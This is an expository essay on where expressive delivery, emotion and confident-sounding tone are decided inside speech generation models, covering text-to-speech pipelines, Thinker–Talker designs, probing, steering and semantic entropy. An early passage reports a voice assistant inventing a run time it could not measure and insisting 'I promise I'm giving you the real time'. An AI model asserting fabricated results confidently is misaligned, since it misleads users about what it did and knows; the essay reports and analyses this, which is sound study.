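# Where expressive style is decided inside end-to-end speech generation models

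## What a voice model produces and how its inner states are studied

Speech generation models are neural networks that produce spoken audio. A text-to-speech system reads a given text aloud. A speech-to-speech model, the kind behind ChatGPT's voice mode, takes in a person's speech and generates a spoken reply. Prosody means the pitch, timing, loudness and voice quality of speech. Delivery is the broader term for how a voice speaks given words, and also includes emotion, pauses and laughter. In SSML, the common markup language for synthetic voices, users control intonation by specifying pitch targets, ranges, contours and rates (Vigneaux and Cole, 2026, *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis*). End-to-end models don't need such instructions. They compute the delivery internally while they generate the sound, and no part of the network is labeled to show where this happens.

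Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He's Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue* describes an April 2026 podcast interview in which Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, watched a clip of ChatGPT's voice mode. In the clip, a TikTok creator known as Husk asks the assistant to time a mile run, tells it to stop a few seconds later, and hears that the run took over ten minutes. When Husk objects, the assistant repeats itself in a confident-sounding voice, "I promise I'm giving you the real time." Altman explained that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. If Husk had then asked for the capital of France and the same assured voice had answered "It's Paris," a listener could not have told by ear that this answer rested on a well-learned fact while the reported time had no basis.

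The tone may have come from the words, since anyone reading "I promise" aloud would tend to read it firmly. The part of the network that turns words into speech may have settled on a bright, steady manner for the whole conversation, or the part that renders the sound may make everything sound equally polished. The model's internal activations may also have carried a trace of the fact that it had no timer. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) reviews research finding that human speakers convey how certain they are through timing, intonation, loudness and voice quality, so such a trace could have affected how the model sounded.

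The clip is one joke by one creator, and Landymore describes the voice from impression, without measuring pitch or timing. The clip also shows an old model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates that voice mode to the GPT-4o era and reports its replacement, GPT-Live, in July 2026. In a clip made soon after, Husk asked the new model how often the letter E appears in "seventeen", and it answered "two" instead of four, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, tested three assistants with 60 prompts each about false claims. ChatGPT Voice repeated the claim 13 times and Google's Gemini Live 14 times, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. However, the auditors scored only the words, and a third of their prompts openly asked for a script that presented the falsehood as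 true.

### From a written sentence to sound

The sentence "It's Paris." takes about 0.8 seconds to speak. *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Alibaba that converts text to speech in three stages.

The first component, the backbone, is a large transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and it predicts one item after another. CosyVoice 2 uses a small text model retrained to continue a written sentence with speech tokens, which are codes from a finite set that each stand for a short slice of audio. At 25 tokens per second, "It's Paris." becomes 20 tokens. The backbone draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text and the tokens so far, and it stops when it draws an end marker. Because the tokens are drawn at random, two runs on the same text can give different readings.

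Du and colleagues derive the codes from a speech recogniser. Partway through it, they reduce the vector for each slice to a few dimensions, round every coordinate to a whole number between −K and K, and combine those numbers, like digits, into a single code. Eight coordinates with three possible values each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 codes. The rest of the recogniser has to recover the words from the rounded version, so the codes must keep whatever distinguishes one word from another. Recovering English words hardly requires a sigh or a rising pitch (Mandarin words do depend on pitch), so experiments are needed to find out how much of the delivery the codes keep.

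The acoustic decoder turns the 20 tokens into a mel-spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each band of frequencies from moment to moment. The grid has 50 columns per second, two for every token, which makes 40 for this sentence. The decoder works by flow matching: it fills the grid with random noise and then moves every cell toward speech in small steps. In training, each cell travels in a straight line. At time t, between 0 and 1, it holds

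x(t) = (1 − t) · noise + t · speech

and the network learns to predict the velocity, which is speech − noise. A cell that starts at −0.5 and should end at 1.5 has a velocity of 2 and passes 0.5 halfway. In actual use there is no target to aim at. The network estimates the velocity from the tokens, a sample recording of the desired speaker and a numerical summary of that speaker's voice, and CosyVoice 2 makes ten such estimates. A vocoder, a network that converts spectrograms into sound, then writes out the waveform at 24,000 values per second, or 19,200 for the whole sentence.

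Nothing in this chain is labeled "pitch", so researchers measure fundamental frequency (F0), the physical quantity that listeners hear as pitch, from the finished recording. A voice with an F0 of 200 Hz repeats its wave 200 times a second, or once every 120 values of the waveform. F0 typically falls at the end of "It's Paris." and rises at the end of "It's Paris?"

The backbone sets the length of the spoken sentence before the decoder starts, because the decoder gives every token exactly two columns and so cannot stretch a pause. It is harder to tell from the design alone where the rest of the delivery is decided. Du and colleagues intend the backbone to handle only "semantic information" and the decoder to add acoustic detail such as timbre, the character of an individual voice. But they also feed the backbone tokens from a reference recording so that it will imitate the recording's accent,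 prosody, emotion and style.

Other systems replace the spectrogram with a neural audio codec, a compression network in which an encoder turns sound into vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with codes from learned lists called codebooks, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of them. Many codecs use several codes for each slice through residual quantisation, in which each level encodes what the previous levels left over, as *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) explains. For example, if the number to encode is 7.3 and the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, the nearest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. A second codebook with −2, 0 and 2 reduces the remainder to 0.3, and a third with −0.3, 0 and 0.3 reduces it to zero. Real codecs do the same with vectors. According to *On The Landscape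 of Spoken Language Models* (2025), the first code carries most of the information, though this does not necessarily include the melody.

Vigneaux and Cole study two text-to-speech systems of this type, CSM and Fish Audio S2. CSM produces 12.5 frames per second with 32 codes in each, which comes to 320 codes for "It's Paris." S2 runs at 21.5 frames per second with 10 codes in each, or roughly 170. (CSM's codec computes its first code separately and builds the residual stack beside it.) For efficiency the backbone writes only the first code of each frame. A depth model, which is a small transformer, fills in the others from the backbone's internal state. With h for that state and q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on for the codes of one frame, the probability of the frame is

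p(frame) = p(q₀ | h) × p(q₁ | q₀, h) × p(q₂ | q₀, q₁, h) × …

So the melody could reach the sound through q₀, or it could pass from h directly into the later codes without leaving any sign in q₀. Developers often call q₀ the "semantic" code. Mousavi and colleagues warn that this name is misleading, because such tokens are closer to phonetic units and typically carry no meaning.

In a speech-to-speech model, the Thinker chooses the words and the Talker turns them into speech tokens. Designs differ in how much of the Thinker's internal state the Talker receives. A text-to-speech system has no Thinker. It receives the text "It's Paris." and doesn't work out the answer itself. Experiments on CosyVoice 2 or CSM can therefore show where anger or a questioning melody comes from, but not whether delivery depends on a model's confidence in its answer. Most experiments that locate delivery inside a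 network used text-to-speech systems.

### Reading hidden states and changing them

At each layer and each position in a sequence, a network holds a vector of numbers called its hidden state, such as the h in the formula above. These vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how researchers work with them. In a simplified example, two neutral recordings have the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, 3), and two angry recordings have (4, 2) and (4, 4). The later layers set the loudness of the voice from the second number and do not use the first, but the researchers do not know this.

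A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property off hidden states. Here it would learn that a first number above 2.5 means "angry", and it would always be right, even though the later layers don't use that number. A high score proves that the information is present in those hidden states, but not that the network uses it. *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes throughout the backbone of a text-to-speech system to find the layers where emotions separate most cleanly.

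An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses an internal value. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the value with the one it takes on another input, and lets the run continue. In the neutral state (1, 1), replacing the first number with its value from the angry state (4, 2) gives (4, 1), and the loudness stays the same. Replacing the second number instead gives (1, 2), and the voice gets louder.

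The two inputs should differ in only one respect, so Vigneaux and Cole pair utterances that have the same sentence and voice but end in either a full stop or a question mark. They score each swap on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the altered recordings move, on average, all the way to the other condition. If questions normally end 2 units higher than statements, and a swap raises the end of the statements by 1.5 units, the score is 0.75. A high score shows that the swapped value affects the output. However, the value may also carry other information, since a whole hidden state includes the wording and the voice as well as the melody. A different part of the network might also be able to produce the same change.

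A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to hidden states during generation. The usual recipe is a difference of means:

v = mean(h | angry) − mean(h | neutral)

In the example, the angry mean is (4, 3) and the neutral mean is (1, 2), so v = (3, 1). The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. At α = 1, the neutral state (1, 1) moves to (4, 2), which matches one of the angry recordings, and the second coordinate, which controls loudness, rises from 1 to 2. At α = 4, the state would move to (13, 5), far from any of the recordings, and pushes that strong can damage a real voice. Pushing along the probe's own direction, (1, 0), would not change the loudness at any strength. A similar effect occurs outside the toy example. Vigneaux and Cole found a probe direction that separated questions from statements but barely changed the melody.

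The vector v also captures any other differences between the two groups of recordings. To isolate emotion as much as possible, Wang and colleagues compare emotional and neutral speech from the same speaker, using the same transcript when one is available. After adding the vector, they rescale the state to its original length. They also test a random vector of equal size, because a large enough change in any direction will alter the speech somehow. If the steering vector outperforms this control, shifting the state in its direction is enough to change the delivery, though the model may never make that shift in ordinary use.

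### Doubt about an answer, a word or a sound

Researchers use "uncertainty" for several properties of a voice model, and a finding about one may not hold for another. Semantic uncertainty is how much a model's possible answers to a question differ in meaning. This doubt about the answer is the kind a listener would want to hear.

The next word can be hard to predict even when the answer is not in doubt. A model that reliably names Paris as France's capital may be equally likely to begin its answer with "Paris" or "It's". Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out the next-word probabilities are, in nats. Two equally likely openings give ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, even when both lead to the same answer. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), which compares uncertainty measures on language models that take audio as input, notes that the probabilities of whole answers also mix variation in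 wording with doubt about meaning.

The spread over possible speech tokens arises later still, once the words exist. If four codes are equally likely for the next slice of sound, the entropy is ln 4, about 1.39 nats, but this may be only because there are many ways to say "Paris". A text-to-speech system also has plenty of this spread, even though it is given the words to say and has no answer to be unsure about.

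*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure for doubt about the answer, called semantic entropy, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to catch invented answers. They put the same question to a model several times, changing only the random seed. They then group the replies by meaning: two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "France's capital Paris" share a group. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups,

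SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

where x is the question, the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the replies in group c. When a model's probabilities are out of reach, a discrete version takes the share of sampled replies in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten.

Imagine ten replies to the question about the letter E in "seventeen". If nine of them are "four" and one is "three", the discrete version gives

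−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats

If four are "four", three are "three" and three are "two", it gives

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.361 ≈ 1.09 nats

Three equally likely answers would give an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10 nats, and ten replies that all differ would give the maximum, about 2.30 nats. If a model's voice reflected its uncertainty, its replies should sound more hesitant at 1.09 nats than at 0.33.

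If all ten replies are "two" and that answer is wrong, the semantic entropy is still zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, but misses errors a model makes consistently. An assured tone on a consistent error would mislead the listener, yet it would match the model's lack of uncertainty. The invented run times look more like arbitrary errors. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, Husk heard "over ten minutes" in one clip and 7 minutes 42 seconds in another, though two clips are far too few to calculate semantic entropy.

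Semantic entropy is useful for detecting wrong answers but far from perfect. The standard score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of tasks and text models, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) reports results for models that answer questions about audio. On multiple-choice questions, the discrete version of semantic entropy with ten samples scored 0.708, compared with 0.740 for the probability of the most likely first token alone.

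Grouping answers by meaning sometimes fails. Farquhar and colleagues show a case where "1 October 1998" and "1998" counted as different answers. The problem can be worse with small models. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with five samples per question and found higher semantic entropy for correct answers than for wrong ones. Anyone comparing a small speech model's voice with its semantic entropy would first have to check that the entropy tracks the model's errors.

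Doubt may also be detectable without repeated sampling. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, trained a small classifier on a text model's internal values at the first token of its answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. Such classifiers did better than the sampling methods they tested, including semantic entropy. Like a probe for anger, this probe for doubt has a limit. It shows that information about a coming error can be present when the answer begins, but not whether such information affects a voice. Testing that requires changing the information and measuring the resulting speech.

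## What reaches the part of the model that speaks

Suppose a user asks a voice assistant for the capital of Australia, and its language model picks the word "Canberra". The model may have given that word a probability of 0.95, or only 0.40 with the rest spread over "Sydney" and "Melbourne". This difference can affect the voice only if it is reflected in the inputs to the component that produces the sound. Developers have made quite different choices about what to pass to that component.

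### Text and tokens only

In the oldest arrangement, a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the question, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, their paper on a conversational model from the laboratory Kyutai, object that a cascade takes several seconds to respond and ignores whatever a transcript leaves out, such as the user's emotion and accent. Information is also lost between the language model and the text-to-speech system, which receives the word "Canberra" without its probability or the alternatives.

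Cascades remain common, even with models that could do without them. The tutorial *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni, a speech-to-speech model from Alibaba. The whole model answered aloud in about 0.7 seconds through Alibaba's cloud service. On a company's own machines, the fast serving software could run only the Thinker, so the tutorial recommends connecting it to a separate text-to-speech system. How a company installs a model, as well as how its developers designed it, can therefore affect what reaches the voice.

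Some speech-to-speech models pass only tokens by design. In the model that Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mini-Omni-Reasoner*, built for spoken mathematics problems, the Thinker alternates between two tokens of reply and eight tokens of silent reasoning. The Talker converts each reply token into audio tokens and receives none of the reasoning:

audio tokens for word piece j = Talker(reply token j)

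If the silent reasoning included "this could also be Sydney", none of that would reach the Talker unless it changed the reply.

In *An LLM Is All You Need*, a paper from the company AveraLabs, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) impose the same restriction so that they can train the two halves separately. They train the Talker without the Thinker, on recordings with word-by-word transcripts. The tokens that pass between the two carry timing as well as words. Every 80 milliseconds the Thinker produces either a piece of a word or a timing code, and a single pause code can reserve up to twelve further frames, or 0.96 seconds. The Thinker therefore sets these pauses, while the Talker has to infer pitch and loudness from the words and their timing.

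### Hidden states alongside the words

The names Thinker and Talker come from Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which describes a connection that carries more information. For each word, the Talker receives both the Thinker's hidden state and the embedding of the chosen token, a fixed vector that the model looks up in a table.

Qwen Team gives separate reasons for using hidden states and tokens. The Talker starts speaking before the Thinker has finished the reply. At the word "It's", the tokens do not yet show whether the sentence will continue "Canberra, of course" or "Canberra, if I remember correctly", but the hidden state may already carry some of the coming tone and attitude. Hidden states are less useful for pronunciation because they mostly reflect meaning. "Sofa" and "couch" may have very similar states although they sound nothing alike, and the token specifies which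 word to say.

Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, a paper from Meta, combine the same two ingredients by adding them:

u = e + φ(h)

Here e is the embedding of the word, h is the hidden state, φ is a trained linear projection that converts h to the Talker's dimensions, and u is the Talker's input. The Talker is CosyVoice 2, a text-to-speech system that receives only e when used on its own. The added term φ(h) connects it to the network that produced the answer.

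In a two-dimensional example, suppose the embedding of "Canberra" is (2, 0). If φ(h) is (0.1, 0.5) when the probability is 0.95 and (0.1, −0.3) when it is 0.40, the Talker receives (2.1, 0.5) in the first case and (2.1, −0.3) in the second. The embedding is the same in both, so the whole difference comes from the hidden state.

The hidden states that reach the Talker sometimes come from a network other than the one that finds the answer. In Ao and colleagues' model, a separate module of 0.5 billion parameters writes short progress remarks to fill the silence during long reasoning. The Talker receives that module's hidden states while speaking a remark and the Thinker's while speaking the final answer. A hesitant-sounding remark would thus reflect the small module's state, which depends on the Thinker's reasoning only through another projection.

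Hidden states can also carry traces of reasoning that the user never hears. *SHANKS* (2025) retrained Qwen2.5-Omni to reason silently while the user is still talking, and passed only the reply tokens and their hidden states to the Talker. The network computes those states after processing the silent reasoning, so a doubt that arose during that reasoning could reach the Talker, whereas Mini-Omni-Reasoner's tokens would not carry it.

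### How the Qwen-Omni models changed

Alibaba's later models no longer pass the hidden states of the reply.

| Model | Hidden states of the reply text | Tokens of the reply text | Other inputs to the Talker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | Yes | Yes | The Thinker's context from the conversation so far |
| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | No | Yes | Conversation history, audio and visual features, a system prompt of its own |
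| Qwen3.5-Omni (2026) | Not among the listed inputs | Yes, interleaved with speech tokens | Conversation history, audio and visual features, a prompt that specifies the voice |

Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) justifies the change mainly by arguing that tokens and embeddings are "effectively information-equivalent" for text. This is true of embeddings in a lookup table, where each token has exactly one vector, but not of hidden states, which depend on everything that came before. "Canberra" has one embedding but can have a different hidden state in every conversation. Earlier the same year, Qwen Team had justified passing those states on the grounds that they convey tone and attitude. Tokens therefore specify which words to say, but not everything a hidden state might contribute to how those words sound.

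The other reasons are practical. If a safety filter or a search tool rewrites the reply, the new words can go straight to the Talker, whereas the hidden states would still reflect the old words. Developers can also give each half its own system prompt (a standing instruction), one for the style of the wording and one for the style of the voice. Qwen Team kept the audio and visual features because some tasks need them. Speech translation, for instance, should preserve the original speaker's prosody and timbre.

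Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) again describes a Talker that works from the Thinker's text output, the conversation history and the multimodal representations. The main change is a rule for mixing text and speech tokens in one sequence. The ratio of speech tokens to text tokens can never exceed the ratio for the whole item. For example, if a reply has 10 text tokens and 40 speech tokens, the Talker can produce at most 12 speech tokens after the first 3 text tokens. Qwen Team introduced the rule to prevent skipped words, mispronunciations and ambiguous readings of numbers. It keeps the speech from getting ahead of the text, but it gives the Talker no added information about the Thinker's uncertainty.

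The comparison is less clear because captions in both later reports still describe the Talker as receiving "high-level representations directly from Thinker", a phrase from the Qwen2.5-Omni report. The phrase could refer to the audio and visual features, or it could be left over from the earlier report. The main text on Qwen3-Omni is explicit that the Talker no longer receives the text representations, and Chen and colleagues, who built AveraLabs' Thinker from Qwen3-Omni's, understand it the same way.

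### A written speaking instruction

A Thinker can also describe the delivery in words. In JD.com's *JoyAI-Talker* (2026), the Thinker can put a natural-language instruction before its reply, for example to speak softly, slowly and sadly. It can also place markers inside the reply for ten kinds of vocal events, including laughter, a sigh, a cough and an "uhm". The Talker then speaks the reply in a fixed assistant voice, following the instruction and markers.

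JD.com's engineers acknowledge an "Information Bottleneck at the Interface", by which they mean that exact pitch movements and tiny hesitations in the user's voice do not fit into a written instruction. The same limit applies to the Thinker's own state. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, but the Talker would receive only what the Thinker put into words about it.

The Talker could probably follow an instruction to sound unsure, because its training data included hesitant speech. The engineers took expressive performances from films and conversational media and used voice conversion to transfer them to the assistant's voice. But the Thinker bases its instructions on its understanding of the user, the dialogue and the intended communicative effect, a list that doesn't include its confidence in the answer. A user who sounds upset may therefore get a gentle voice whether the model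 is confident or guessing. When the Thinker gives no instruction, the Talker infers a style from the text alone.

This design does make it easier to trace where the delivery comes from, because the instruction is ordinary text. A developer can read which tone the Thinker specified and edit the instruction to hear what changes.

### One network for text and sound

Moshi has no separate Thinker and Talker. Its backbone takes in the user's speech, its own speech and its own text, and at every 80-millisecond frame it computes one state, z. *RetroThinker* (2026), which builds on Moshi, summarises the order of events: the model predicts a text token, and a depth model then uses the backbone's output to predict the eight audio codes of that frame. As formulas,

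text probabilities = softmax(Lin(z))

probabilities of audio code k = softmax(Depth(z, text token, earlier codes of the frame))

where Lin is a linear layer and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. Défossez and colleagues call the text stream an Inner Monologue, and they introduced it because it makes the spoken language much better.

In this design, the vector z that determines the text probabilities also goes to the depth model, which generates the sound. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" has 0.05, their scores differ by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, the scores differ by ln(0.40/0.35), or about 0.13. Since the same z always gives the same scores, z must differ between the two cases, and so must the depth model's input, even though the chosen word is the same. This doesn't show what the backbone and the depth model each contribute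 to the pitch.

The guarantee applies only to the frame in which the backbone picks the text token. A word like "Canberra" lasts perhaps 0.6 seconds, or seven to eight frames, but its text takes up only the first one or two. The rest are padding, which makes up about 65% of the text stream in conversational English. Each padding frame has a new z, and the backbone may or may not carry the earlier probability forward.

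A design that adds projected hidden states offers no such guarantee, even at the start of the word. A language model computes the probability of "Canberra" from its state just before the word. A state from just after the word, or from a middle layer, need not preserve that probability, and a projection to fewer dimensions may remove it. Some designs discard information deliberately. *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-using voice model that rescales the projected state to length 1 before it reaches the Talker. Rescaling turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.6, 0.8), so the Talker loses anything encoded only in the vector's length.

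### The bottleneck argument

For a Talker that receives only the tokens of the reply,

p(speech | tokens, doubt) = p(speech | tokens)

Suppose two questions both have the answer "Canberra", an easy one for which the Thinker gives the word a probability of 0.95 and an obscure one for which it gives 0.40. The Talker receives the same input both times. Individual readings will still vary, but over many repetitions they will have the same distribution. The delivery cannot differ because of the probability. (A value of 0.40 may also reflect a choice between wordings and not doubt about the answer.)

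The argument depends on holding the Talker's whole input fixed, and in ordinary use doubt can change that input in several ways.

The most obvious way around the bottleneck is hedging. If the Thinker is uncertain, it may write "I think it's Canberra", and a Talker trained on human recordings may speak those words more tentatively. Word order matters when speech starts before the text is complete, because a Talker given "Canberra, I think" may speak the name firmly before it receives the hedge. AveraLabs' pause codes and JoyAI-Talker's "uhm" marker work similarly, since the Thinker generates them together with the words. These signals convey doubt only if their use tracks the Thinker's uncertainty, and a model may also write "I think" as a polite phrase.

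Conversation history is a weaker source of information about what the Thinker knows. Qwen3-Omni's Talker receives the earlier text, so it could react to a user's "Are you sure?" or to the difficulty of the question. The Talker is a kind of language model, with 3 billion parameters to the Thinker's 30 billion, and might have learned that people answer obscure questions more slowly. But that would be the Talker's own estimate of the difficulty. If retraining made the Thinker forget Australian geography and it still happened to answer "Canberra", the written history and the reply would be the same as before, so the Talker could not detect the change from them.

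Audio features can carry uncertainty that comes from the sound of the question. If a user mumbles and "Australia" could be heard as "Austria", the Thinker may split its probability between Canberra and Vienna. A Talker that receives features of the same muffled recording has some basis for sounding tentative, even though it never receives the probabilities. Qwen Team describes these features as coming from the Thinker, and a spoken question occupies audio positions. If the features come from the Thinker's deeper layers, they may also include the results of processing the question, possibly with signs that the Thinker lacks the answer. In that case, dropping the hidden states of the reply would have removed only part of the Talker's access to the Thinker's internal state.

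Because of these exceptions, a researcher who finds that wrong answers sound more hesitant than right ones has to rule out differences in wording, pauses, history and the sound of the question before concluding that a hidden signal of doubt is the cause. A cleaner test is to change the Thinker's internal state while keeping every token the same. By design, this cannot change the speech in a system like AveraLabs', but whether it would in Qwen2.5-Omni or Moshi is an open question.

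### Open routes that may go unused

A Talker that receives a hidden state may use little of it, just as a network may not use information that a probe can read. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model whose Talker adds the Thinker's projected states to the codes of the audio so far, multiplying each by a learned scale. Training could in principle shrink the scale for the Thinker's states until they had little effect on the output, although the Talker needs them to produce the right words.

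Training also determines whether the Talker is penalised for ignoring the Thinker's uncertainty. Ao and colleagues used an in-house text-to-speech system to resynthesise all the spoken replies in their training data in a single voice. If that system worked from the text alone, as such systems usually do, the recordings did not reflect the Thinker's uncertainty. The Talker could still benefit from h, for instance to anticipate how a sentence will continue, but it could not learn from these recordings that a low probability should sound different.

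The Duopra experiments provide direct evidence that at least one Talker uses the hidden states. Chen and colleagues trained a Thinker to call tools, such as searching a shop and filling a basket, which shifted its hidden states and made the speech less intelligible. They then froze the Thinker and retrained only the projection, so that its output pointed in nearly the same direction as before the tool training. On 2,000 replayed sessions, this retraining raised the average cosine similarity to the original Talker input from 0.929 to 0.974, where 1 means the same direction.

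The team compared the two projections while keeping the text, the timing and the Thinker fixed. The share of wrong characters in Chinese fell from 6.01% to 2.58%, and the share of wrong words in English fell from 9.74% to 7.66%. Since the words to be spoken were the same, the change must have come through the hidden-state route. The size of the gain is less certain, because the team measured it on the same 221 utterances it had used to choose the projection from four candidates.

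The experiment measured how accurately a recogniser transcribed the speech and how closely the voice matched the original, but not pitch or hesitation. The voice match barely changed. The words become garbled when the projection drifts, so the Talker clearly depends on it, but this could be because the Talker uses it to identify and pronounce the words.

### What commercial makers disclose

Amazon's technical report on its voice model Nova Sonic (2025) names three parts: a speech encoder, a core multimodal language model and a "speech renderer". According to the report, the model adapts its speech to the tone, style and content of what the user says, and customers can steer the tone with written prompts. The report does not specify whether the core model passes text, tokens, hidden states or a mixture to the renderer.

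Amazon's description of the whole as a "unified architecture" doesn't show what reaches the part that speaks. Qwen Team called both Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni a "cohesive single model", although the Talker receives the hidden states of the reply in only one of them. Amazon's testing doesn't show this either. Its safety evaluations check that prosody and tone "remain appropriate", and its testers look for vocal tones that could manipulate people, but the report lists no test of whether the voice sounds less sure when the answer is less reliable.

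A model may be hard to examine even if its design is published. Alibaba released Qwen3-Omni's weights, so researchers can alter its internal values and listen to the result. But Alibaba offers Qwen3.5-Omni through an API, so outsiders can send questions and record the replies but can't replace a hidden state.

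## Whether the language model or the acoustic decoder sets the emotion

Once the words reach the part of a model that generates speech, two networks can still shape how they sound: the backbone, which is itself a language model, and the acoustic decoder. An angry tone may already be in the backbone's tokens, or the decoder may add it. Nearly all the evidence again comes from text-to-speech systems, which read text they are given and don't compose an answer.

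### What each network receives

A user can set the emotion in CosyVoice 2 by supplying a short recording for the system to imitate. An angry recording gives both networks information about the anger. The backbone receives the recording's transcript and speech tokens, and the decoder receives its spectrogram and a speaker embedding (a numerical summary of the voice).

In the previous version of the system, both the backbone and the decoder received the speaker embedding. Du and colleagues removed it from the backbone because they found that it also contains information about how the person speaks, which made the prosody less natural. The generated voices still resembled the reference speakers about as well as before, so the decoder can supply the speaker's identity on its own.

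A test of written instructions by Du and colleagues suggests that the backbone has more influence over style. Users put an instruction, such as a request to sound happy, before the text, so only the backbone receives it. The test used 29 instructions on 290 Chinese samples, and native speakers rated how accurately and naturally the speech followed them. The average was 4.06 out of 5 with the instructions and 2.28 without them. The ratings also cover speaking rate, dialect and role-play, so they do not isolate emotion.

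*IndexTTS2* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the video platform Bilibili that makes this division of labor explicit. The model takes one recording for the voice and another for the emotion. A small network converts the emotional recording into a vector, e, which only the backbone receives. During training, a classifier tries to identify the speaker from e, and the small network learns to prevent this, so that e retains emotion and rhythm but not the voice.

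The decoder of IndexTTS2 receives the tokens, the voice recording and the backbone's last hidden states. When the Bilibili team removed those hidden states, emotional similarity to real recordings barely changed (0.887 with them, 0.888 without), while the word error rate rose from 1.9% to 2.8%. The tokens therefore seem to carry nearly all the emotion that this measure detects, unless the voice recordings in the test were emotional. The backbone's special training on emotional speech mattered far more, since without it similarity fell to 0.689 and listeners' ratings of the emotion fell from 4.22 to 2.82 out of 5.

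### Giving the two networks different emotions

For *CoCoEmo*, Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test on CosyVoice 2, in which one network received an emotional recording and the other a neutral one. When the emotion went to the backbone, the steps were

tokens = backbone(text, emotional recording)

spectrogram = decoder(tokens, neutral recording)

and in the other condition the two recordings changed places. For each of 300 samples, the team generated the same sentence in the same voice in an angry, sad, happy, surprised and neutral version. They measured F0 and energy (the physical counterpart of loudness) throughout each version, brought the contours to a common length, and compared all ten pairs.

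They scored each pair with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

Here x and y are the two contours and cov is their covariance. Suppose one version has an F0 of 190, 200 and 210 Hz at three moments. A second version with an identical contour scores 1. If the second version has the same melody 20 Hz higher, its variance is still about 66.7, but the score is 133.3 / (133.3 + 400) = 0.25. The coefficient falls when the melody changes shape or the whole voice gets higher or lower. If the emotional recording had no effect on the contours, the five versions would agree closely, so a lower average coefficient means a larger difference between the emotions.

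The average F0 agreement was 0.109 when the backbone received the emotion and 0.305 when the decoder did. For energy, the averages were 0.308 and 0.737. Wang and colleagues conclude that the backbone is the main source of emotional prosody.

However, some of the disagreement between versions is unrelated to emotion. Even two neutral readings of a sentence will differ, because the backbone samples its tokens. The natural baseline would be five versions in which both networks receive the neutral recording, but the appendix that defines the agreement score doesn't include one.

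The speaking rates are a clue to how much this matters, because the decoder cannot change a sentence's duration. If the team had reused one neutral token sequence for all five versions, the speaking rate should hardly have varied when only the decoder's recording changed. But its standard deviation was 0.518, three quarters of the 0.691 measured when the backbone received the emotion.

The backbone most likely generated new tokens for each version. If so, the decoder condition can serve as a rough baseline, because it contains the same random variation plus any effect of the decoder. Random variation alone would give an F0 agreement of about 0.305 or higher, so it could not explain the drop to 0.109. The backbone's influence would therefore be real, while the decoder's might be small or zero.

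Alternatively, the team may have reused the tokens, and their measure of speaking rate may be noisy. In that case, only the backbone condition would contain random variation, and part of the gap between 0.109 and 0.305 would come from sampling. Repeating the neutral condition a few times would settle the question.

The test also covers only some aspects of delivery. A voice can become tense or breathy without much change in its F0 or energy contour, and the decoder may contribute more to such qualities. Listeners did not judge which emotion they heard in the two conditions.

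The tokens can carry emotion even though they come from a speech recogniser. *Preserving Prosody in Speaker Anonymization* (2026) points out that CosyVoice 2's tokeniser does not explicitly encode prosody, and therefore gives prosody features to both the backbone and the decoder. Du and colleagues likewise added a pitch objective to the tokeniser's training, which reduced pronunciation errors. But tokens can differ between an angry and a sad reading without specifying the exact pitch. They fix the timing, and the decoder may infer a plausible pitch contour from the rest of the sequence.

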